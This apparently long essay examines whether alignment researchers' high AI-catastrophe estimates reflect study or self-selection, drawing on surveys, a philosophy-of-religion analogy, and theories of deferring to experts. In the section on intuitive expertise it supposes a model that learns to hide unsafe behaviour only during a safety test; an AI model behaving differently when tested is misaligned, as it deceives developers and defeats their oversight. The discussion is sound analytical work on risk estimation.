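People who know more about alignment tend to be more worried, for several possible reasons. Reading about the subject may make people worried, or people who are already worried may read more about it. Something else, such as having friends in the field, may cause both. Or people may start reading with a range of opinions, and those who find the arguments weak may stop.

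| Cause | Estimates before study | Effect of assigning study at random | People who give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry leads to study | Already higher among those who choose to study | None | About as worried as those who continue |
| Study leads to worry | The same for everyone | Estimates rise | Less worried, because they have studied less |
| Friends lead to both | Higher among people with friends in the field | None, unless the course also brings new friends | About as worried as others with similar friends |
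| The unpersuaded stop reading | The same for everyone who begins | None, if the results include those who stopped | Less worried than those who continue |

Most surveys measure knowledge and worry at a single point in time, so any of these causes would produce the same correlation. More than one may well contribute.

The correlation doesn't even show whether study makes people more or less worried. In the threshold model, people who entered the field averaged 23%, while the whole population centred on 5%. Suppose years of study then reassured every entrant somewhat, lowering their average to 15%. A survey would still find that people who had studied alignment gave estimates three times as high as the population's, and many readers would conclude that study causes worry.

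### Prior thought in ESPAI

In ESPAI, machine learning researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought less.

The much wider gap in one table by Grace and colleagues, 71% against 34%, is almost certainly an error. The table lists 1,113 people in one group and 621 in the other, so these percentages would mean that about 1,000 of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But only about 1,020 of all 2,704 respondents gave it at least 10%. That would leave about 20 such answers among the roughly 970 people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount, a far lower rate than in either of the other groups.

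The error matters because the survey's preprint relied on this table. In the survey that accompanied the XPT, examples of rare events had sharply lowered the public's estimates. Grace and colleagues argued that such examples would be unlikely to have the same effect on machine learning researchers, since those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. That inference would be weak even if the table were correct, because it assumes that the extra thought caused the higher estimates.

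The gap between 5% and 9%, about 0.6 in log-odds, is more believable, and it is small enough for selection to explain all of it. If opinions are as spread out as in the threshold model, a correlation of about 0.26 between worry and amount of thought would produce a gap of that size between the half of the population that has thought more and the half that has thought less, even if thinking more changed nobody's estimate. Grace and colleagues say the result is hard to interpret for this reason.

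### What happens when researchers meet the arguments

Field's survey also included a small experiment. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk, read a short text that Field had assigned at random, and rated the statements again. There were four texts:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about powerful technologies that mostly concerns ones other than AI
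- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *WIRED* article on preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline

Afterwards, respondents agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks, and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field did not find the shift statistically significant and does not give its size in the text. People who read Aschenbrenner's scenario responded much like those who read the *WIRED* article, so some of the shift may have come from answering the same questions twice.

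This is weak evidence against a learning effect, because the experiment could have missed a fairly large one. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If each person's two answers correlated at 0.8, a comparison of two texts would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether people overstate the risks, so a text could have closed a third of that gap without Field detecting it.

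The reading also took less than five minutes, and 47% of respondents already knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, so many of them may have read nothing new. Field thinks the lack of movement supports the idea that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change. It may, but five minutes of reading would be unlikely to change an expert's mind in any field. Some readers also had specific objections. Two complained that their text extrapolated a trend without giving a reason to think it would continue. Someone who rejects an argument for a reason like that has still learned something from reading it.

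Field took the nine statements from the transcripts of a much more intensive project. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented the standard arguments and asked what they thought. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 40 never did. The researchers were also fairly evenly split on the argument for instrumental convergence.

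Thirty of the 55 machine learning researchers had not heard of AI alignment before, and those who had were only a little more likely to accept the argument. So the argument can persuade researchers on first hearing, which counts against the idea that it convinces only people who were already worried.

The figure of 55 is generous, though, because it includes everyone who agreed at any point in the conversation. Fifty-eight people called the argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Some may have changed their minds as they talked, and others may have agreed only to be polite.

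Many of those who rejected the argument thought alignment would be manageable. They said developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, testing would catch the failures, or alignment didn't need to be perfect. These are opinions about difficulty, and a general argument that the problem exists gives people little reason to change them. Someone would probably have to study particular alignment methods, and how they have failed, to find out whether testing catches the failures.

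Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the best evidence here that exposure to the arguments changes people, and it seems to conflict with Field's result. But Gates's interviewees judged their own change from memory, with no comparison group, while Field's respondents answered the same questions before and after. A lasting effect could include becoming surer that the argument is wrong. Although Gates approached researchers who had not chosen the subject, those who agreed to an hour of questions about the future of AI may have been unusually open to it.

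### Famous changes of mind

Unlike the surveys, public conversions seem to show a person's opinion both before and after. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, moved much of his research toward safety at about the same time, also after concluding that human-level AI could come far sooner than he had expected.

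Neither man went into AI because it frightened him, so entry selection can't explain why they are worried now. Their opinions are therefore better evidence than those of someone who joined the alignment field already convinced. But both mainly changed their minds about how soon powerful AI would arrive, after seeing what language models could do. They were learning from progress in AI, so their change of mind is little evidence about whether studying alignment research makes people think alignment is harder.

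People have also moved in the other direction. Alexander Turner's doctoral research included theorems about why AI systems might tend to seek power, but in 2024 Turner published an essay arguing that many of the arguments for AI catastrophe are wrong. This case is more relevant to alignment difficulty than Hinton's, because Turner's view changed after years of technical work on the problem. Joseph Carlsmith's small move toward the superforecasters' figure mostly reflected deference rather than learning, because their arguments had not persuaded him.

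A list of such cases can't show which direction is more common. A founder of the AI field who decides that AI threatens humanity is front-page news, while a little-known researcher who stops worrying may tell only a few colleagues. Suppose that 50 people who study alignment become much more worried and 50 become much less worried. If a fifth of the first group make the news but only a fiftieth of the second do, the public will hear of ten people who became more worried and one who became less worried. The bias could run the other way within the alignment field, where an insider who turns against the field's arguments attracts more attention than one who still agrees with them.

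A better method is to choose the people first and then track how their views changed. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Since then, Hinton and Bengio have become much more worried about AI risk, while LeCun has remained dismissive. Three people are far too few to support a conclusion, but the prize committee did not choose them for their opinions on the risk. Researchers could do the same with everyone who gave an invited talk at a leading machine learning conference in 2015, including those who have never commented publicly on the risk.

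### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are far more likely to believe in God than other philosophers are. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, compares three earlier surveys in which 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, against 12% to 24% of other philosophers. A believer might say that the specialists know the arguments about God's existence best and have found them convincing, while a sceptic might say that believers choose the subject. There is a similar dispute about whether alignment researchers' estimates come from studying the problem or from who chooses to study it.

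Helen De Cruz, a philosopher, surveyed professional philosophers of religion and graduate students. She invited them through a mailing list and two blogs, and analysed 139 responses. Respondents described in their own words why they had specialised in the subject, what they believed, and whether their beliefs had changed, especially since they became philosophers. Two graduate students then sorted the answers into categories.

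De Cruz reports how many current theists used to be atheists or agnostics and how many current atheists and agnostics used to be believers. One can use those figures to estimate where people started. The table leaves out 21 respondents whose beliefs were harder to classify, and it counts everyone who did not report a conversion as having stayed on the same side.

| | Began as believers | Began as non-believers | Total now |
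|---|---|---|---|
| Theists now | 74 | 11 | 85 |
| Atheists and agnostics now | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| Total at the start | 86 | 32 | 118 |

Among philosophers who remained in the field, 73% were believers at the start and 72% were at the time of the survey. Study therefore had almost no net effect on the share of believers in this group, and nearly all of the group's difference from other philosophers comes from who entered the field.

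The same data can suggest that studying philosophy of religion either promotes or undermines faith, depending on whether one counts from people's original views or their current ones. Of those who began as believers, 14% lost their faith, while 34% of those who began as non-believers found one. But 36% of the current atheists and agnostics used to believe, while only 13% of the current theists used to be atheists or agnostics. Both calculations are correct. They point in opposite directions because the field began with so many believers that a small share of them came to about as many people as a large share of the non-believers. Asking today's alignment researchers how many of them used to be unworried would be misleading for the same reason.

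Only 18% of these philosophers reported little or no change in their beliefs. Many said that their views had become better grounded or less extreme, and a few described losing their faith as a painful shock. The overall balance of opinion in a field can therefore stay roughly where selection at entry put it, even if the field is full of people who think hard and revise their views. People can also select into a field without an agenda. About 44% mentioned their upbringing or religious identity as a reason for specialising, but only 7% mentioned defending or spreading their views.

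Study may also change how people judge arguments without changing their conclusions. First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012) quotes De Cruz on an earlier survey in which philosophers rated the strength of arguments about God. She first thought the ratings mainly reflected confirmation bias, with theists and atheists each preferring arguments for their own side. A closer analysis of individual arguments suggested that specialising in the subject also made a difference. Similarly, an alignment researcher might reject half the usual arguments for catastrophe after studying them and still give the same estimate.

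The 2018 survey's weakest point is that it reached only people still in the field. Suppose that 24 believers had lost their faith, twice as many as in the table, and that half of them had then left for other work. Believers would have fallen from 75% to 65% of the original group, but they would have made up 72% of those who stayed. De Cruz would have received exactly the same answers, even though study had reduced belief considerably. Her respondents were also recalling their earlier beliefs from memory, and many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they had a specialism to leave.

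De Cruz argues that self-selection alone gives philosophers no compelling reason to doubt their own views, though it can create an echo chamber in which those views seem more widely accepted than they are. *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, written by two philosophers of religion, criticizes the field more harshly as too partisan and too polemical. De Cruz's position is reasonable for a specialist who can examine the arguments directly, but it is much less reassuring for an outsider who can only count how many specialists believe.

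The parallel with alignment is imperfect. Most people acquire a religion in childhood, while most alignment researchers first met the arguments as teenagers or adults, when their opinions may have been less fixed. The evidence about AI also changes every few months, unlike the main evidence about God, so alignment researchers have more to learn. And a philosopher who loses faith can go on studying religion, as many atheists do, while someone who decides that alignment is easy has less reason to continue. Learning effects could therefore be larger in alignment, but departures could distort them more. In both fields, though, specialists can differ greatly from their colleagues before they begin their work.

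### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could learn much more from an experiment larger and longer than Field's, and it would not be especially difficult to run. They would recruit machine learning researchers and doctoral students with no particular interest in alignment, and pay them enough that curiosity was not their main reason to take part. Before any teaching, each participant would estimate the probability of catastrophe and, separately, the probability that developers will have no working way to align advanced AI when it arrives. Without the separate question, a change in someone's view of governments or deployment could look like a change in their view of alignment.

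The organisers would then assign participants at random to one of three groups. The first would study alone, taking a 30-hour alignment course with readings and a remote tutor. The second would take the same course in person, in a group that included people from the field. The third would take an equally long course on another technical subject, such as computer security. If estimates of difficulty rose only in the group that met in person, social influence would be a more likely cause than the course content.

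The choice of readings could easily determine the result, so half of the alignment students could follow a syllabus chosen by pessimists and half one chosen by optimists. If each syllabus moved students toward the opinions of the people who chose it, the experiment would have measured persuasion. To test whether students had also gained knowledge, the organisers could ask them to predict the results of unpublished alignment experiments. If the students who became more worried also predicted those results better, that would be good evidence that their worry came from understanding. Even then, skill at predicting experiments on current models might not extend to more capable ones.

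Everyone would answer the same questions again after six months, two years and five years, including those who dropped out in the first week. The organisers would pay people for these answers whether or not they finished the course. They would then compare everyone assigned to each group, because comparing only those who finished would bring back the selection that random assignment had removed.

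The study would need only about 72 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, if opinions are as spread out as in the threshold model and people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7. Since some people would probably drop out, 100 in each group would be safer. Paying 300 people $50 an hour for 30 hours each would cost $450,000, about twice what Open Philanthropy paid superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument. Comparing the two syllabuses reliably would take more people.

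A cheaper version could use places on existing programmes. MATS turns away most applicants, and those who narrowly miss a place are probably similar to those who narrowly get one. MATS could record every applicant's estimates, hide them from the people who choose the fellows, and ask both groups again two years later. Nearly all applicants are already interested in AI safety, so the results would be weak evidence of how study affects sceptics. Even without a follow-up, though, the first round of answers would show how far applicants' estimates differ from those of other machine learning researchers before the programme has taught them anything.

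## Rules for choosing whose estimates to defer to

Most people who want a view on alignment will never spend years studying it, so they have to defer. That means they adopt or lean toward someone's estimate because of who that person is, without judging the argument themselves. This is common and usually sensible, as when a driver accepts a mechanic's diagnosis, but it is harder when two mechanics disagree.

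The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between rival experts. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or isn't confident enough in them to use them to judge the experts. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

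Novices can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, but they can watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, but warns that quick, smooth answers may show only practice at debating.

In alignment, judging experts by their debates favours whichever side has more full-time defenders, because of the imbalance in arguments that Sempere described. This makes debates a poor guide for the people who most need one.

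Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have learned the methods and accepted the claims it considers fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the institution that grants it. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* explains how outsiders can check a whole field even when they can't follow its work. Few people can judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and its licences. Particle physics has no such obvious test, but it can be checked indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work.

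Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can interpret and no link to another field that has one. Only people who already have some expertise in such a field can recognise its experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

Alignment is partly an island, a field that outsiders can't check. Anyone can see whether a chatbot follows instructions, so outsiders can to some extent check the people who train current models. But nobody can yet see whether a method works on systems far more capable than people, and a fellowship or job in alignment doesn't show that someone knows. Nguyen also suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for fields that outsiders can check only with great difficulty, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash. This term may fit alignment better, since a test will come eventually, but in finance the crash itself was the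 first test that outsiders could understand.

Nguyen argues that people who disagree about an island's subject can't settle the matter by consulting its experts, because they will also disagree about who the experts are. He also argues that people who pick experts using their own judgment will tend to pick ones who share their mistakes, and then become more confident because those experts agree with them. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or bad faith. A reader who already suspects that alignment is hopeless will find the pessimists perceptive and the optimists naive, and if the suspicion is wrong, could read for years without finding out.

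He thinks experts can still be useful on islands, because someone with partial knowledge can recognise a better thinker, such as an adviser who keeps raising objections that turn out to be good on reflection. This advice is realistic for a machine learning researcher deciding which alignment researchers to take seriously, but it helps a complete novice very little.

Novices can find out about experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such evidence is most useful when only one of two rivals has a stake. But AI company staff own shares, and many alignment researchers depend on donors who worry about AI. Superforecasters probably have the least to gain from either answer, which counts in their favour but doesn't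 show that they know the subject.

Goldman is more concerned about biases that a whole discipline shares, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias again. Selecting experts by their opinions produces a shared bias even if nobody in the field has a motive to mislead.

### Why counting heads misleads

Agreement among most experts is not always a good reason to side with them. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no support to the guru's opinion, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru.

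He makes this precise with probabilities. Let H be a claim, such as "present alignment methods will fail on AI far more capable than people". Suppose a novice already knows that expert X believes H. Learning that expert Y also believes it should make the novice more confident only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

So Y must be less likely to go along with X when X is wrong. For example, suppose the novice starts at 50%, and X would believe H 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. X's opinion triples the odds, which takes the novice to 75%. What Y's agreement adds depends on how Y reached it:

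- If Y is a blind follower, the novice should stay at 75%.
- If Y checked X's reasons, and would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, the novice should move to about 82%.
- If Y is as reliable as X and worked entirely separately, the novice should move to 90%.

A similar rule applies to numerical estimates. Suppose n people's estimates have equally large errors, with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

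(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent people would achieve the same precision with a smaller group, whose size is

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| People consulted | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the correlation ρ between people's errors is 0.1, a thousand people's estimates count as about ten independent ones, and no number of people can count as more than ten, because the limit is 1/ρ. Twenty people whose errors correlate at only 0.05 would also count as about ten. A survey of thousands therefore loses much of its apparent advantage over a small panel. Someone who wants a better estimate should look for people who learned about AI from different sources, and worry less about sample size.

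ρ has to measure the correlation between people's errors, because people who are all correct will agree even if they didn't copy each other. Nobody can calculate it for alignment, because that would require knowing the right answer. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices should assume experts are independent unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. His objection seems right for alignment researchers who read the same few books as students, and for machine learning researchers who learned the same professional distrust of speculation.

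Even the effective number measures only precision, since averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares.

### Track records and the dispute over Yudkowsky

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Some statements that only an expert can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day everyone there will know. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special knowledge, even if the novice doesn't know what it is.

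The most important claims about alignment can't be checked yet, so people judge those who make them by their records on related subjects. Ben Garfinkel, a sceptic within the alignment community, did this for Eliezer Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a response to an essay in which Yudkowsky expressed near-certainty that misaligned AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and many newcomers give his estimates great weight. Garfinkel argues that newcomers should give them no more weight than the estimates of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on the subject.

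Garfinkel's main evidence is a series of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small group with little computing power to write a program that improved itself and abruptly transformed the world. Progress in AI has since relied heavily on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalls believing in at the time.

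Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. One critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly high-school essay, and Yudkowsky has disowned his early work. In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel replies that few young people decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years working to prevent it. The old prediction also closely resembles the current one. But Garfinkel concedes that the post did little to defend its overall claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve.

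The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes the more fundamental objection that scoring people by their visible mistakes rewards those who say little. He argues that almost anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people without embarrassing predictions have mostly avoided making bold ones. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would correct for that and still give his general outlook a lot of weight, because few others identified the important questions so early. Garfinkel answers that the first person to take an unpopular theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have got there first by being too confident.

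Ngo also thinks the exact probability rarely matters for decisions. Rohin Shah, another researcher, gave a counterexample. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if that likelihood is below 50%. Ngo prefers to ask what each outlook recommends and then find a compromise. As Shah pointed out, this still requires a weight for each outlook, and lowering a weight from 0.5 to 0.3 redirects a fifth of the money.

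Ngo's advice suits someone deciding which research ideas to explore, while Garfinkel's is better for someone who wants a probability. Even on Garfinkel's reading, Yudkowsky's record mostly concerns how and when powerful technology would arrive. It gives good reason to distrust near-certainty from him, but little evidence about whether alignment is easy. It also covers only one person. A fair comparison would score the old predictions of everyone prominent in the debate, including the people who were sure nothing much would happen.

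### Whether anyone could have learned to judge this

A track record shows whether someone has been right, but not whether their experience could have taught them to judge a new question. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied skilled intuition in people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they largely agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must contain regular patterns that indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and clear, quick feedback to learn those patterns.

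Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some of their tasks and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein think such "fractionated" expertise is the rule, and that professionals find it hard to tell where their own skill ends. An expert's confidence is therefore an unreliable guide to their skill.

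Alignment researchers meet both conditions for some questions about current models, because they can try a training method and see within days what the model does. But neither they nor machine learning researchers, company staff or superforecasters have had any practice with systems more capable than people, so nobody's intuition about the hardest part of the problem meets both conditions.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, and infected them because he didn't wash his hands. Something similar could happen to developers who train a model until it passes a safety test. If the training has only taught the model to hide unsafe behaviour during that test, every pass will make them more confident without good reason.

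Even when an estimate of alignment difficulty rests on explicit arguments as well as intuition, the arguments usually supply only the premises. Someone then has to decide, largely by intuition, whether each premise deserves a probability of 40% or 70%.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne calls experts who move outside the area where they learned their skill "epistemic trespassers", and he thinks we should doubt that they are reliable. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted vitamin C with much less success.

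By this standard, nearly everyone who gives a catastrophe estimate is trespassing, since the estimate depends on machine learning, company behaviour, international politics and the resilience of society. The rule can't disqualify machine learning researchers without also disqualifying alignment researchers. The blogger Noah Smith asks in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, which is a serious problem for a young field. If alignment researchers define alignment as their territory, every outside critic becomes a trespasser, including those with relevant knowledge that the field lacks.

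### Deferring to one group

The case for deferring to alignment researchers is that what they have learned about the problem may outweigh the bias that selection gave them at the start. Garfinkel thinks it is better to follow the average view of people who have thought hard about AI risk than the view of any one of them, but adds that selection may have made their average estimate too high. Surveys of alignment researchers have also been too small to provide a good average.

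Views about catastrophe probably influence who becomes a machine learning researcher less than who becomes an alignment researcher. A reader who defers to machine learning researchers on how hard alignment is should rely on their direct answers in the ESPAI survey, where most called alignment harder than other problems in AI, rather than on their 5% estimate for extinction or a similar outcome. The weakness of deferring to them is that many barely know the research on supervising more capable systems.

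Goldman's preference for track records seems to favour superforecasters. They are practised at deciding which specialists to believe, so a novice who defers to them is in effect delegating that decision. But they learned that skill on questions where they soon found out whether they had trusted the right people. And citing their low extinction estimates as proof that alignment is easy means deferring to them on the wrong question, as their review of Carlsmith's argument showed.

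### Pooling the estimates

If no group is clearly best, one could combine their estimates, for example the superforecasters' 0.38%, the machine learning researchers' 5%, and 20% for alignment researchers. The 20% is invented, but it is close to the average that OpenAI respondents gave in the small poll of people working on long-term AI issues.

The plain average is (0.38 + 5 + 20)/3, or about 8.5%. The alternative is to convert each figure to log-odds, average those, and convert back:

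(−5.57 − 2.94 − 1.39)/3 = −3.30, or about 3.6%

The methods differ because the plain average barely changes when a small probability becomes even smaller. If superforecasters had said 0.038%, the plain average would still be about 8.3%, but the log-odds average would fall to 1.7%. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about modelling the uncertainty in such estimates, treats the log-odds method (which it calls the "geometric mean of odds") as a sensible default, but accepts that there is a reasonable case for the plain average.

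The choice of method depends on why the groups disagree. The plain average is appropriate if only one of the three groups is right and the reader can't tell which. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if all three figures are noisy estimates of the same quantity, but it also requires the errors to fall evenly on both sides of the true value, which selection gives a reason to doubt.

The result also depends on how much weight each group gets:

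| Weights | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Half to alignment researchers, a quarter to each of the others | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| Half to machine learning researchers | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Half to superforecasters | 6.4% | 2.0% |

People who think alignment researchers understand the problem best will choose the second row, while those who think selection has distorted the researchers' views will choose one of the last two. The choice of weights therefore depends on which side of the original dispute someone takes. Equal weighting treats the three groups as equally trustworthy, which almost nobody in the debate believes, so it isn't neutral either.

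The 0.38% and the 5% are answers to different questions, so their average doesn't answer either. The same opinion may also enter the pool more than once. Superforecasters in the XPT could read surveys of machine learning researchers and may have moved their estimates toward the results. Ngo warns of a cycle in which people defer to people who are themselves deferring, until those who did the original thinking have little influence. Asking people what they would estimate if they ignored others' opinions would reduce the problem, though few could do so accurately.

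Pooling estimates is still better than picking the most quotable figure, because it keeps a reader from being completely wrong in the way any one group might be. In the table, fairly different weights all give answers between 2% and about 11%. But this range is narrow partly because it comes from only three numbers, and choosing a different representative for any group would change it.

### Deferring to nobody

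The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this exercise. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes such figures as speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification". Governments have to set priorities, and they don't spend much on the possibility of an alien invasion even though nobody can rule it out. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

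The blogger titotal gives a reason to agree with them in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Analysts can estimate future deaths from terrorism by extrapolating from past attacks. A similar analysis for AI would have too few cases to show a trend, and would probably produce a very low probability of extinction. That figure would describe current technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

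Their critics mostly accept that the estimates are unreliable, but deny that this makes them useless. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track whose predictions about AI come true. This is a good defence of short-run forecasts, but a much weaker one of forecasts about extinction by 2100, since nobody will score those in time to use the result.

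Another objection is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that strict rules on AI are unnecessary either. A government that ignores all the estimates will still act as if the risk were some particular size, perhaps without noticing. Garfinkel says that if he had ten hours to judge whether some application of nanotechnology would work, he wouldn't try to learn the chemistry, and he certainly wouldn't ignore the people who had already thought about it.

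How much this dispute matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. It is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is more than ten times the measure's cost, expressed as a share of the loss a catastrophe would cause. If the measure costs 0.01% of that loss, the probability only has to exceed 0.1%, and all three groups' estimates are above that. If it costs 5%, the probability has to exceed 50%, and none of their estimates are that high. A government has to decide whether to believe the superforecasters or the others only when the threshold falls in between, such as 3% for a measure that costs 0.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for cheap measures, but a proposal to stop training new models would be expensive, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess it without some view of how likely disaster is.

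Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers don't have to ask for it as probabilities. He promotes other tools for handling the uncertainty. These tools can keep a guess from being mistaken for a measurement, but someone still has to choose which experts to ask.

### Splitting the question

A different approach is to stop asking any group for the whole answer. Different people know about each of the four things that have to happen before misalignment causes a catastrophe:

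| Part of the question | Who could judge it | What they know about |
|---|---|---|
| Will advanced AI arrive in the period? | Machine learning researchers, company staff, superforecasters | Trends in AI progress, unreleased models |
| Will developers lack a working way to align it? | Alignment researchers and outside evaluators, but only for systems like today's | Experiments on current models |
| Will somebody deploy it anyway? | Specialists in regulation, business and international relations, superforecasters | How companies and governments have handled other dangerous technologies |
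| Will nobody correct the failure in time? | Specialists in computer security, epidemics and disaster response | Past attacks, outbreaks and accidents |

This follows Kahneman and Klein's advice to trust people on the tasks where they have had feedback, and it reduces trespassing. It also limits the damage from selection. If alignment researchers' estimate in the second row is twice the true probability, the final estimate will also be twice as high as it should be, but their opinions about governments and armies will no longer affect it. The table also shows a gap in the existing surveys, since the four groups whose estimates people usually quote do not include specialists in disaster response or computer security.

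However, the parts are not independent. Whether a company deploys a misaligned system depends on whether the misalignment is obvious or hidden, and experts on regulation would have to learn which it is from alignment researchers. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four probabilities is one and a half times too high, the final estimate will be about five times too high.

People would also disagree about who should judge which part. The review of Carlsmith's argument shows how much this matters. Using the superforecasters' medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, and Carlsmith's own figures for the other three premises, gives about 10%. Using the superforecasters' medians only for high-impact failures and disempowerment, and Carlsmith's figures for the rest, gives about 0.25%. This fortyfold difference comes almost entirely from who judges whether the world would contain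 the failure. Superforecasters can reasonably claim to know more about how institutions respond to crises, but no institution has yet faced a crisis that a more capable opponent was trying to prolong.

Part of the second row has no suitable judge. Alignment researchers can say how often a method fails on today's models, and machine learning researchers can check their experiments. Neither group has had any feedback on whether the method would still work on a system whose reasoning people can't follow. Two researchers could agree about every experiment so far and still put the chance that it would work at 10% and 90%, and none of Goldman's five kinds of evidence would let a novice work out which of them to believe.
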